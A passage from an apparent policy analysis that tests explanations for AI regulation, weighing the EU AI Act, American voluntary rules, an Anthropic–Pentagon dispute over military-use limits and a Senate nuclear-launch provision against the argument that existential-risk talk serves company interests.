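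The European case is a check on the American results. EU lawmakers agreed to the AI Act's main duties in 2023, long before the incidents. They had no adversary to blame and no agreed test for misalignment, and some European companies and governments objected to the cost. Of the explanations, only mission predicts this outcome well, because the EU already had the job of keeping unsafe products off its market.

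### Is company interest the real explanation?

Some critics would replace all five explanations with one. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the tobacco industry, which fought regulation by insisting that the evidence of harm was too weak. He argues that AI executives instead talk up enormous future dangers so that present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look minor, and so that only the makers of AI seem able to control it.

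Kayser-Bril's main evidence is from 2023. Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium that March and then didn't observe one. By September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was repeating the warning about extinction and praising the voluntary rules that companies had designed. Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that the executives saw how well the story worked and kept telling it than that they met in secret to agree on it.

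Much of the American record fits this argument. Companies got voluntary testing, a voluntary accord and a say in choosing their own auditors, while rules on bias disappeared. But the argument explains the form of the rules better than which dangers officials chose to address. American presidents never adopted the warning about extinction, so it can't have done much to distract them. Researchers were promoting AI safety well before executives had a European law to fight. Belfield notes that more than 8,000 people signed an open letter in 2015 asking for safe and beneficial AI. In Europe, the warnings also added to companies' duties.

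In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic kept its limits on military use at the risk of losing the government's business. This is the strongest counterexample to the idea that the company talked about safety to win favour with the government, because that motive should have led it to give up the limits.

Rivals took over the contract, so a defender of Kayser-Bril's view could reply that the industry as a whole lost nothing by it. But Memorandum 11 then stopped those rivals, too, from switching off military AI without approval. Officials took this power from the whole industry because they wanted it for themselves, as the explanation from mission predicts and the one from company interest does not.

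The dispute also reached Congress, where company interest may explain more of the outcome. Members introduced several bills that, according to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, would have written Anthropic's limits into law. In July the Senate Armed Services Committee approved only a narrower text, which bars AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Nearly all the practitioners in the survey supported a rule like that, and it would have very little effect on AI companies' business.
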